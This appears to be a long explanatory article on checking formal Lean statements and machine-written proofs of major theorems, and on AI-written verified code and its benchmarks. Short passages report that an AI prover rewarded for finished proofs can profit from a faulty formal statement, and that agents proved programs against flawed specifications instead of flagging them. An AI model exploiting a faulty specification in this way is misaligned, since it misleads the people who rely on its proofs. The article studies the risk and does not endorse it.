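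Sometimes the mistake is in the original problem. Erdős Problem 978 asks whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by a certain kind of power. Several attempts to write it in Lean revealed that the published wording had left out necessary conditions, and the maintainer of the Erdős problems website corrected the wording.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned in February 2026 that the risk of proving a claim on a technicality is greater if an AI system wrote the formal statement as well as the proof. A system rewarded for finishing a proof benefits from a mistake that makes the statement easier to prove, whether or not the mistake is deliberate.

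### Ways to check a statement

A good first step is to try to prove the opposite. For Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, this takes one line:

```lean
example : ¬ FermatsLastTheorem :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

Google DeepMind runs AlphaProof on new contributions to Formal Conjectures to catch faulty formal statements. Axiom Math's *verify_proof* describes a checking tool that can test whether a submission disproves a statement instead of proving it. Disproofs reveal only statements that are too strong. To find statements that are too weak, someone can have a prover try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone, or look closely at any surprisingly short proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports that most of the proofs and disproofs AI systems found across the collection revealed a faulty statement when people inspected them.

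Definitions need tests of their own, as in Mathlib. The faulty definition of a perfect number fails when someone tries to prove that 6 is perfect, because it gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12, not 6. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are tests like this or basic facts about a definition, and nearly all of them have proofs. Like tests for programs, these tests cover only what their writers thought of. But a single theorem can sometimes be enough. No other finite simple group has the same number of elements as a sporadic group, so proving that a definition gives a simple group of the right size would show that the definition is correct. For the largest sporadic group, which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, that proof would be a big project.

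Expert reading catches mistakes that no prover can, such as a formal theorem that is true and interesting but differs from the one in the paper. It works best when there is little to read, so Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization favors problems that need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib.

Experts also make mistakes when they judge formal statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* gives an example based on a linear algebra textbook exercise, in which the Lean version omits the hypothesis that the vector space has finite dimension. The paper describes this hypothesis as essential, but the theorem is also true in infinite dimensions, because the axiom of choice guarantees the subspace that the exercise asks for. The Lean version is therefore true and more general than the exercise.

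Language models can help experts decide what to read. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. The whole run cost under $7, so this is useful for screening, but someone still has to go through the false alarms. The model was much worse at recognising a wrong translation than a missing condition or a wrong definition.

Another approach is to have a person or model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original claim, then compare the translation with that claim. Names can mislead the translator. Someone who sees `FermatsLastTheorem` may write down the familiar theorem from memory, adding a condition the Lean statement lacks without noticing. Replacing the names with meaningless ones helps, but the translator also has to read every definition the statement depends on. Bastounis and colleagues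 argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, so it rules out only a perfect translator.

Two people can also formalize the same theorem independently and prove that their versions are equivalent. This catches mistakes that only one of them made, but not a condition that both left out because the source didn't mention it. Two copies of the same AI model are likely to make the same mistake.

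Proving that two versions of a theorem are equivalent doesn't show that they mean the same thing. Any two true statements are equivalent, so once both versions have proofs, Lean will accept that each implies the other even if they are unrelated. In this sense, the classification of finite simple groups is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. Proving that the definitions agree for every object is much more informative. For example, such a proof would fail for the faulty `IsPerfect`, which disagrees with Mathlib's definition of a perfect number about 6.

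Checking a formal statement is easier if people agree on it before anyone has a proof. When someone announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, the Formal Conjectures collection already contained a statement of the conjecture, and a Lean proof checked against that statement confirmed the result. The same happened with the Hopf problem, a question about the six-dimensional sphere. An early statement can still be wrong, but its author has no proof to fit it to, and other people have time to find mistakes. Epoch AI used the collection for 50 of the 68 problems in a new benchmark and had AI systems formalize the other 18. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* warns that Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

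Most theorems have no such statement already written. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), the mathematician Timothy Chow points out that a Lean version of a lemma in a preprint is much harder to check than a Lean proof of a famous conjecture, and that even with a cooperative author, an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version matches the original. Many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are about questions so specialised that nobody had written them in Lean before. Anyone who wants to rely on one of these has to check both the proof and the statement that came with it.

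## Three large machine-written proofs and how they were checked

In the Xena Project post, Buzzard gives four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is true because Lean checked it:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

A person has to answer the first question but can use programs to answer the other three. This matters because AI systems now write Lean proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Reading 400 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 16 years to finish the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic released in September 2026, and about 22 years to finish the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November.

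### Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, so the theorem was already known to be true without Lean. A complete check was still worth having because the version Wiles presented in 1993 contained a gap. A reviewer's question exposed it two months later, and Wiles took a year to repair it.

Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write the Lean proof. They took 11 days in August and produced about six billion tokens (word fragments). People occasionally suggested priorities, but they wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents followed the argument from the 1990s. A solution of aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ would give an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic curve, with very unusual properties. Wiles's method shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem by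 Ken Ribet then shows that the form would have to be a type that doesn't exist.

The statement was easy to check because it involves only whole numbers, and the project also derives Mathlib's version of the theorem from it. The definitions inside the proof are harder to judge, because the agents had to define many objects that Mathlib lacked. A wrong or narrow definition can't harm the final theorem, whose statement uses none of them, but it could mislead someone reusing part of the proof. The agents also proved the big theorems of Ribet and others only in the special cases they needed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* quotes a warning from the project's documentation that none of these results "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem".

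The agents also reviewed each other's intermediate statements. On the last day, one agent calculated a case and found a counterexample to a lemma that another had approved after arguing that it was true. Such reviews save work, but the proof's correctness doesn't depend on them, because a sound kernel would have rejected any proof of the false lemma.

Compiling the proof was harder. During the run, the agents used a platform called Prove2Me, which compiled each of about 30,000 theorems separately and assumed the other theorems its proof relied on. This saved memory, but a theorem marked "proved" on the platform was not yet fully checked. For instance, two theorems could have relied on each other. When someone on the team asked whether the whole theorem was formalized, a Claude agent replied that it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The next morning the team recompiled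 all 29,511 theorems in the final proof, and a day later it built them as a single Lean project.

Buzzard put the 13 million lines in a sandbox on his computer, tried to compile them and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, where it compiled. Anthropic measured a clean build on a machine of about that size at 5 hours and 52 minutes.

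For the last two questions, Anthropic ran comparator, which found that the theorem matched a reference statement and used only the three standard axioms. Comparator also rechecked the whole proof with Lean's kernel. Nanoda, slightly modified to run faster, accepted the proof too. Anthropic ran these checks itself, but it has published the code, so anyone with a big enough computer can repeat them.

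All four answers are therefore yes, although the code would be difficult to maintain. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. When the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the main proof files changed and 19% needed individual repairs. When asked to assess the work two weeks later, Claude itself called it unreadable as mathematics and unsuitable for Mathlib in its present form.

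### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. Let u be the velocity at each point and time, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an outside force:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0

The first equation is Newton's second law, with the acceleration of a small piece of fluid on the left and the sum of friction, pressure and the outside force on the right. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

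In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Charles Fefferman's official description gives four versions, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution:

| Version | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all of space | none | every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | a box that repeats in every direction | none | the same |
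| C | all of space | a smooth one | for some start and some force, no smooth flow of bounded energy lasts forever |
| D | a box that repeats in every direction | a smooth one | for some start and some force, no smooth flow lasts forever |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of statements C and D that some 10,000 agents produced in 88 hours. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force stirs it into a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin. The fluid's speed grows without bound as time approaches 1, although its total energy stays bounded.

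The force makes such a construction possible. We can choose almost any flow and solve the equation for f, the force needed to produce it. If the flow breaks down, the force normally does too. OpenAI's agents had to find a flow in which acceleration, friction and pressure all become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's description of the code, lists the two main theorems as versions C and D for every positive viscosity. Their statements need more careful reading than Fermat's because both state that no solution exists. They would be trivially true if the Lean definition of a smooth solution included a condition that nothing can meet. A good test would be to compare them with the Lean versions of A to D in Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness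 Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, but nobody appears to have published one.

It also appears that no outside group has published a full recheck like those of the other two proofs. The closest thing is the "navier-stokes-euler" proof in the Lean Kernel Arena, which is probably an export of OpenAI's code. The official kernel and nano-lean both accept it. If the file is OpenAI's, this is good evidence that the proof is valid, but not that the definitions are right. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

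Bastounis and colleagues, who criticised the match between the code and the written paper, accept that the code shows that the theorem is correct. In one of the lemmas they found to be weaker in Lean, the paper's version controls a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs five. The weaker lemma was evidently enough, since Lean accepted the theorem that depends on it.

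People also disagree about whether OpenAI answered the right question. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argues that a company that had clearly solved the problem would claim the million-dollar prize, and OpenAI has said it won't. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI says its goal is to report on its models' progress, and the problem's official wording explicitly allows a smooth force in C and D.

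The objection about the force is more serious. Versions A and C could both be true, so in September it was still unknown whether a fluid can break down without any force. That question may be settled soon. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays Tao's description of a claimed proof that it can. The claimed proof was announced on 20 November and people can read it, but it is still incomplete.

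OpenAI and two mathematicians who had been working on the related Euler equations, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, have also disagreed publicly over credit.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day, 20 November. He had found it with Claude after about six weeks of work. The proof consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. It came with a four-page note but no paper.

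The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. When the real part of s is greater than 1, zeta is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and there is a natural way to extend it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. With z in place of s and other small changes in notation, Mathlib's statement is:

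```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 →
    (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) → z ≠ 1 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

The condition with ¬ excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the one with ≠ excludes the number 1. Zeta has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but a Lean function has to return something there.

Anyone who knows Lean and some number theory can check this definition in a few minutes, provided that `riemannZeta` is correct. `riemannZeta` was easier to trust than a definition written for this proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the definitions more than a year earlier in a journal paper, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and their project had used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A mistake in the definitions would probably have obstructed that proof. Nobody could have fitted the definitions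 to Alpöge's proof, because it didn't exist yet.

Within hours, Andrew Sutherland had compiled the code and run most of the available checkers. This is how things stood at 22:05 UTC on the day of the release, as reported by Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*:

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | no errors | finished at 16:43 UTC |
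| List the axioms of the five main theorems | only the three standard ones | not given |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | identical | not given |
| Run every compiled file through Lean's kernel again | all passed | finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda on the exported proof | accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche on the exported proof | accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
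| con-leche, comparison with the trusted statements | all five match | under 4 min on 64 threads |
| lean4lean on every compiled file | all passed, five of them only with a higher step limit | finished about 21:55 UTC |
| Older versions of con-leche and con-ron | declined, because they don't support one type in the proof | not given |
| comparator, and Lean's kernel on the exported proof | no verdict yet | still running |

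The five theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four others. One of the four is a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The Mathlib comparison matters because an altered copy could have changed what `riemannZeta` means without changing the statement above.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic tool helped to check a proof by an Anthropic employee and an Anthropic model. People don't have to take his word for the results, because he also published the exported proof, a 61.6 GB file, with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters it. Anyone with about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space can check the export without compiling anything. Once independent checkers have accepted an export and matched its theorem to the trusted statement, the result doesn't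 depend on how the file was produced, or even on whether the original code compiles.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered Buzzard's four questions one by one:

1. The statement is correct, because it is Mathlib's, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported file.
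3. The code proves that statement, as both comparator and con-leche confirmed.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by third parties had accepted it.

The official kernel and comparator had finished by then. The communities wrote that they had "full confidence" in the proof and certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

This is much stronger evidence than there was for the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July, which two checkers accepted. To get a false proof past all of these programs, Alpöge or Claude would have needed a single file that exploited a bug in every one, including two with correctness proofs.

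Nobody seems to have reported an error since. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Sutherland also used the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a useful test of the zeta function's definition, because the derivations would probably have failed if the definition were wrong.

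Alessandro Masullo also claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis, in a 940-page draft written without AI. Torres reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it on 20 November, a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof. Those problems may be repairable, or may not be problems at all. Readers have to understand the argument to find out, whereas nobody had to understand Alpöge's proof to check it.

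### Accepting a proof that nobody understands

Alpöge doesn't fully understand the proof either. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote in his note that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense". He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses calculus in a way that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge found a substitute.

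Other people have begun to work out the argument from the code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components. The hardest part shows that a weighted sum over prime numbers stays below a bound throughout very long stretches of the number line. If zeta had a zero with real part greater than ½, the sum would exceed that bound. Zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line with real part ½, so if there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left either, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

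This outline explains how the parts fit together, but not why the ceiling holds. That depends on some of the most technical number theory of recent decades. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Whether this matters depends on what mathematicians want from a proof. Those who only want to know whether the hypothesis is true need nothing more. In an interview recorded before Alpöge's announcement and summarised in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, de Moura argued that a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, provided that people had checked the statement and several kernels had accepted the proof. People without de Moura's stake in Lean have reached similar conclusions. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the proof to stand because a Lean check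 is the strongest available. Hindustan Times calls the verdict as close to a confirmation as anyone can offer for now.

The proof also has a practical use, even if no one can follow it. Ken Ono, a mathematician and founding member of Axiom, said in his interview that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. Their results need only the statement to be true, so they no longer depend on an unproved assumption. This doesn't apply to every paper that assumes a "generalized Riemann hypothesis", because Alpöge's version covers only Dirichlet L-functions. That is enough for Gary Miller's 1976 method of testing whether a number is prime. Christopher Hooley's 1967 theorem on primitive roots assumes the hypothesis for a different family of functions, so it still depends on an unproved assumption.

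Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison takes the opposite view. He said he wouldn't count a Lean proof of 20 billion tokens that nobody can read as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Kontorovich does mathematics because he wants to understand it, so if an AI system gave him a very long proof, he would next ask how it had solved the problem. Neither objection casts doubt on the kernel. Ellenberg could accept that the theorem is true and still think mathematicians lack the reason they were looking for, one they could learn from and use elsewhere. Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, hopes the proof will connect branches of mathematics "like a Rosetta Stone", but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he expects this from a proof that is both correct and understood.

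Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguished between two reasons people may fail to understand a proof. Nobody may have explained it well, or it may be too complex to read in a lifetime. In the first case, mathematicians can work on understanding it, with help from AI. In the second, they would gain confidence in a conjecture that most of them already believed, but their work would otherwise change little.

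The evidence so far suggests that Alpöge's proof can be explained, but that most of it hasn't been yet. In his note, he justified releasing only the code by saying that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he admitted three days later that the number was a joke. The real length is about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary. Other machine-written proofs have become much shorter once someone understood them. In October, OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University summarised its argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

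The four-colour theorem is the best reason for doubt. Tao pointed out in his interview that it still has no conceptually clear proof, fifty years after Appel and Haken's computer proof. Checking a proof mechanically also doesn't prompt anyone to explain it. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing.

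Alpöge intends to write the argument up properly, and peer review will probably have a role again once there is a paper to read. His paper may have the same weakness as OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes equations, since Lean will have checked the code but not the paper. Referees will have to judge its lemmas as they would in any other paper, although they will already have very good reason to believe the main theorem.

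International Business Times reports that the Clay Institute requires a solution to appear in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance among mathematicians, and that at least two years must pass after publication before the institute considers awarding the prize. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. He has published only code and a short note on his own website, so the two years have probably not begun.

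## Proving that a program meets its specification

Because Lean is also a programming language, one file can contain both a program and a proof about it. Take the web shop's page-counting function. A property-based test tried about a hundred inputs, while this theorem covers every input that meets its conditions:

```lean
def pageCount (items perPage : Nat) : Nat :=
  (items + perPage - 1) / perPage

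theorem pages_fit (items perPage : Nat)
    (h₁ : 0 < items) (h₂ : 0 < perPage) :
    (pageCount items perPage - 1) * perPage < items ∧
      items ≤ pageCount items perPage * perPage := by
  sorry
```

`h₁` and `h₂` are preconditions, which must hold before the function runs. Here, the shop must have at least one product and the page size can't be 0. The last two lines before `sorry` are the postcondition, which must hold for the result. Here, the pages must have room for all the products, and one page fewer must be too few.

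The proof that replaces `sorry` is short. The function divides items + p − 1 by the page size p and returns the quotient q as the number of pages. If the remainder is r, then items + p − 1 = qp + r, so items = (q − 1)p + r + 1. Since r is at least 0 and less than p, r + 1 lies between 1 and p. The number of products is therefore greater than (q − 1)p and at most qp, which is the postcondition. The proof covers the case of 10¹⁷ + 1 products, where the floating-point version went wrong.

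The theorem would be false without the precondition that the page size isn't 0. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so the function would return 0 pages for a page size of 0, and the products wouldn't fit. Anyone who uses the theorem in another proof must first show that the page size there isn't 0.

### Loops and automatic solvers

A loop can run any number of times, so a proof can't follow it round by round. It uses a loop invariant instead, a statement that is true before the first round and stays true after every round. This program in Dafny, a language designed for verification, finds the largest number in a list:

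```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
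    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The word `requires` marks the precondition, and `ensures` marks the postconditions. Together, the invariants mean that m is the largest of the first i numbers. This is true at the start, when i is 1 and m is the first number. It stays true because each round compares m with the next number and replaces m if that number is larger. When the loop stops, i equals the length of the list, so m is the largest number in the whole list. This argument is a proof by induction on the number of rounds. Dafny also has to confirm that the loop stops. The loop does stop, because i gets closer to the end of the list each round.

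In Dafny, the programmer writes only the conditions and invariants. Dafny turns each step of the argument into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that searches automatically for a proof or a counterexample. Verus does the same for programs in Rust. In Lean, someone has to write the proof or choose the tactics that build it, though some tactics can finish a simple proof on their own.

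Solvers save a lot of work, but they can fail on a correct program, and it is often hard to find out why. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes solver-based proofs as brittle and hard to debug. De Moura, who co-wrote the solver Z3 before he created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that an AI system can learn nothing from a solver that returns only pass or fail, and that a proof may stop working after the solver is updated. Lean shows what remains to be proved after every step. A Dafny user also normally has to trust the solver, while Lean's kernel rechecks whatever the tactics produce.

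### A specification for sorting

Proving something about a program is useful only if the specification rules out the wrong programs. Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and specifies that its output must be in order:

```lean
def InOrder (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

theorem empty_passes : InOrder (fun _ => []) :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
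```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that no number in the list is larger than one that comes after it. The theorem is about a function that always returns the empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so this useless function meets the specification, and the proof takes one line.

The repair is to require that the output also contains the same items as the input:

```lean
def Sorts (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
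  ∀ xs, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

`Perm` means that one list is a rearrangement of the other. The function that returns the empty list now fails for the input [1], because no rearrangement of [1] is empty. If the new condition required only that the same numbers occur in the input and the output, a function could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2], dropping a duplicate. `Perm` rules this out because it requires each number to occur equally often in both lists.

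For lists of natural numbers, `Sorts` allows exactly one output for each input, so any program that meets it returns the correct result. If the list contained customers sorted by surname, `Sorts` could allow more than one output, because it wouldn't determine the order of two people called Smith.

In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to check specifications. For some of the hardest tasks in their benchmark, they showed in Lean that leaving out any clause would allow unintended behaviour, and that no clause contradicted itself. This check catches redundant clauses, but it can't reveal a clause that nobody thought to include.

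### How well AI systems write verified code

An AI system that starts from a description in English has to write a specification, a program and a proof. VERINA tests these separately on 189 small tasks in Lean. In one task, a function removes the item at position k from a list. The precondition is that position k exists. The postcondition is that the result has one fewer item, the items before position k are unchanged, and each later item has moved one position earlier. Ye and colleagues also wrote wrong outputs for each task, which a good specification must reject.

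*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a stricter test with 161 tasks. For each task, the model writes a specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden one written by people. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the hidden specification.

The table compares later results with the best scores of general-purpose models in the 2025 papers that introduced the two benchmarks. The 2026 figures for CLEVER come from *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026). Those for VERINA come from *P³* (2026), in which agents plan the program and its proof together, and from *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026).

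| What the AI system wrote | Benchmark | First results (2025) | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, judged by tests | VERINA | 72.6% | not given |
| Specification, judged by proofs and tests | VERINA | 52.3% | not given |
| Proof, for a given program and specification | VERINA | 4.9% | 100% proved or refuted |
| Program and proof, for a given specification | VERINA | not given | 74.6% |
| Program and proof, for a given specification | CLEVER | 14 of 161 | 105 of 161 |
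| Specification, with a proof that it matches the hidden one | CLEVER | 3 of 161 | 67 of 161 |
| All of these | CLEVER | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 |

The models, time limits and tools differ, so only large changes are meaningful, and the largest is in proofs. OpenAI's o3 proved 4.9% of the VERINA theorems in one attempt each. Ye and colleagues got 11.2% from a model trained to write Lean proofs, and as much as 20.1% by letting a model revise its proofs up to 64 times using Lean's error messages. Ganguly and colleagues used an Anthropic model without extra training, in a system where agents pass parts of a proof to other agents, sometimes more than 300 of them. The system settled all 189 tasks, either by proving that the given program meets the given specification or by proving that it doesn't. Refutations are fairly common. A system by the company Harmonic had already settled 183 tasks in 2025,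 with 160 proofs and 23 refutations.

An agent that writes both the program and the proof can choose a program that is easy to reason about. In the typical process that *VeriBase* (2026) describes, the agent writes the program, corrects it until Lean accepts it as code, then works on the proof in the same way. If it gets stuck on the proof, it goes back and changes the program. Proving a program correct still takes many more attempts than getting it to pass tests. In *WybeCoder* (2026), as agents get more attempts, the share of programs that pass their tests rises quickly towards 100%, while the share with a proof rises much more slowly.

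The largest benchmark, presented in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), has 12,504 specifications, with 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for having a model write a program and its proof from a formal specification. At least one of the nine models tested solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks (excluding a group of weaker Lean specifications). The tasks differed between languages, but AlgoVeri has matching specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in all three, and Google's Gemini-3 Flash also did best there in Dafny (40%), followed by Verus (25%) and Lean (8%). The automatic solvers used by Dafny and Verus evidently helped the models of that time. By October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues could settle all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean, although their system wrote only the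 proofs.

Programs in ordinary languages are harder to verify than short Lean functions. To test this, Ganguly and colleagues had an AI agent solve competitive programming problems in Rust, then translated the solutions into Lean with a tool called Aeneas. The translation includes details that a mathematical function leaves out, such as numbers that overflow and positions outside a list. Another agent wrote statements about the programs, and the prover that had settled every VERINA task proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000, with half an hour for each. Some of the rest may be false, because nobody had proved them before.

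### Half of the reference specifications were wrong

CLEVER's end-to-end score of 59 out of 161 looks low compared with the other results, largely because of problems with the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of its 161 hidden specifications were arguably wrong. They sent every finding to the CLEVER team, which accepted them all. People had written these specifications carefully, spending an average of 25 minutes on each and another 15 reviewing it.

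Lean's notation caused 48 of the 80 errors. The most common was writing "the list isn't empty and the result is its largest item" instead of "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest item". An empty list makes the first version false, so no program can meet it. Other errors came from misplaced brackets. Misreading the task caused 21 errors.

Failed proofs revealed only about half of the flawed specifications. On most of the rest, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification. Claude did this 34 times. When Bursuc and colleagues examined a sample of successful solutions by hand, they similarly found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were bad translations from another language.

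The agents' own specifications may have been better than the benchmark's. Over several runs, Claude produced a specification that it judged to be a valid reading of the description for 159 of the 161 tasks. Sosso and colleagues inspected these judgements and found them reliable, but the judgements are weaker evidence than a proof because the model was assessing its own work. Many valid specifications failed the test because the English description had more than one reasonable meaning, often for unusual inputs.

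### The lean-zip library

The clearest test of a machine-verified program in 2026 was lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude write it with little human guidance. According to de Moura, the agent first wrote a readable Lean version, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then stated theorems about the code and proved them. The last step, still in progress when he wrote, was to write a faster version and prove it equivalent to the readable one.

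With simpler names, the main theorem is:

```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

In words, compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original, at any compression level. The size limit comes from the proof rather than the program. Lean must be able to verify that every function finishes, so the agent gave the proof a fixed allowance of steps, which was enough to cover data under a gigabyte.

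This theorem alone is a weak specification. A compressor that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it if the decompressor did the same. The library comes with proofs about the compression format, and zlib's tests check that it agrees with other programs. The theorem also covers only data that `compress` produced, and an attacker would send other data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had a Claude agent attack the library. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was correct and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers with sanitizers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib. It found no memory errors in the proved code after 105,823,818 runs, but it did find two faults elsewhere.

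The first bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which no theorems covered. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed data, and the code requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program. The standard tool `unzip` makes this check.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. Computers usually store such sizes as 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had this fault. A theorem about lean-zip couldn't have revealed it, because Lean proofs assume that the runtime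 works.

The clean result for the proved code is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than it seems. Lean manages memory automatically and normally checks that a position in a list is valid before using it, so an ordinary Lean program without any theorems would rarely have memory errors either. Fuzzers also mainly detect crashes, while the main theorem is about getting the right data back.

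Older evidence from CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program, bears more directly on whether proofs prevent wrong output. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and others tested compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs for differential testing. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that they found errors in CompCert's unverified front end, which reads the program text, but none in its verified optimisations. The C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote has no proof like CompCert's.

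### The cost of a proof

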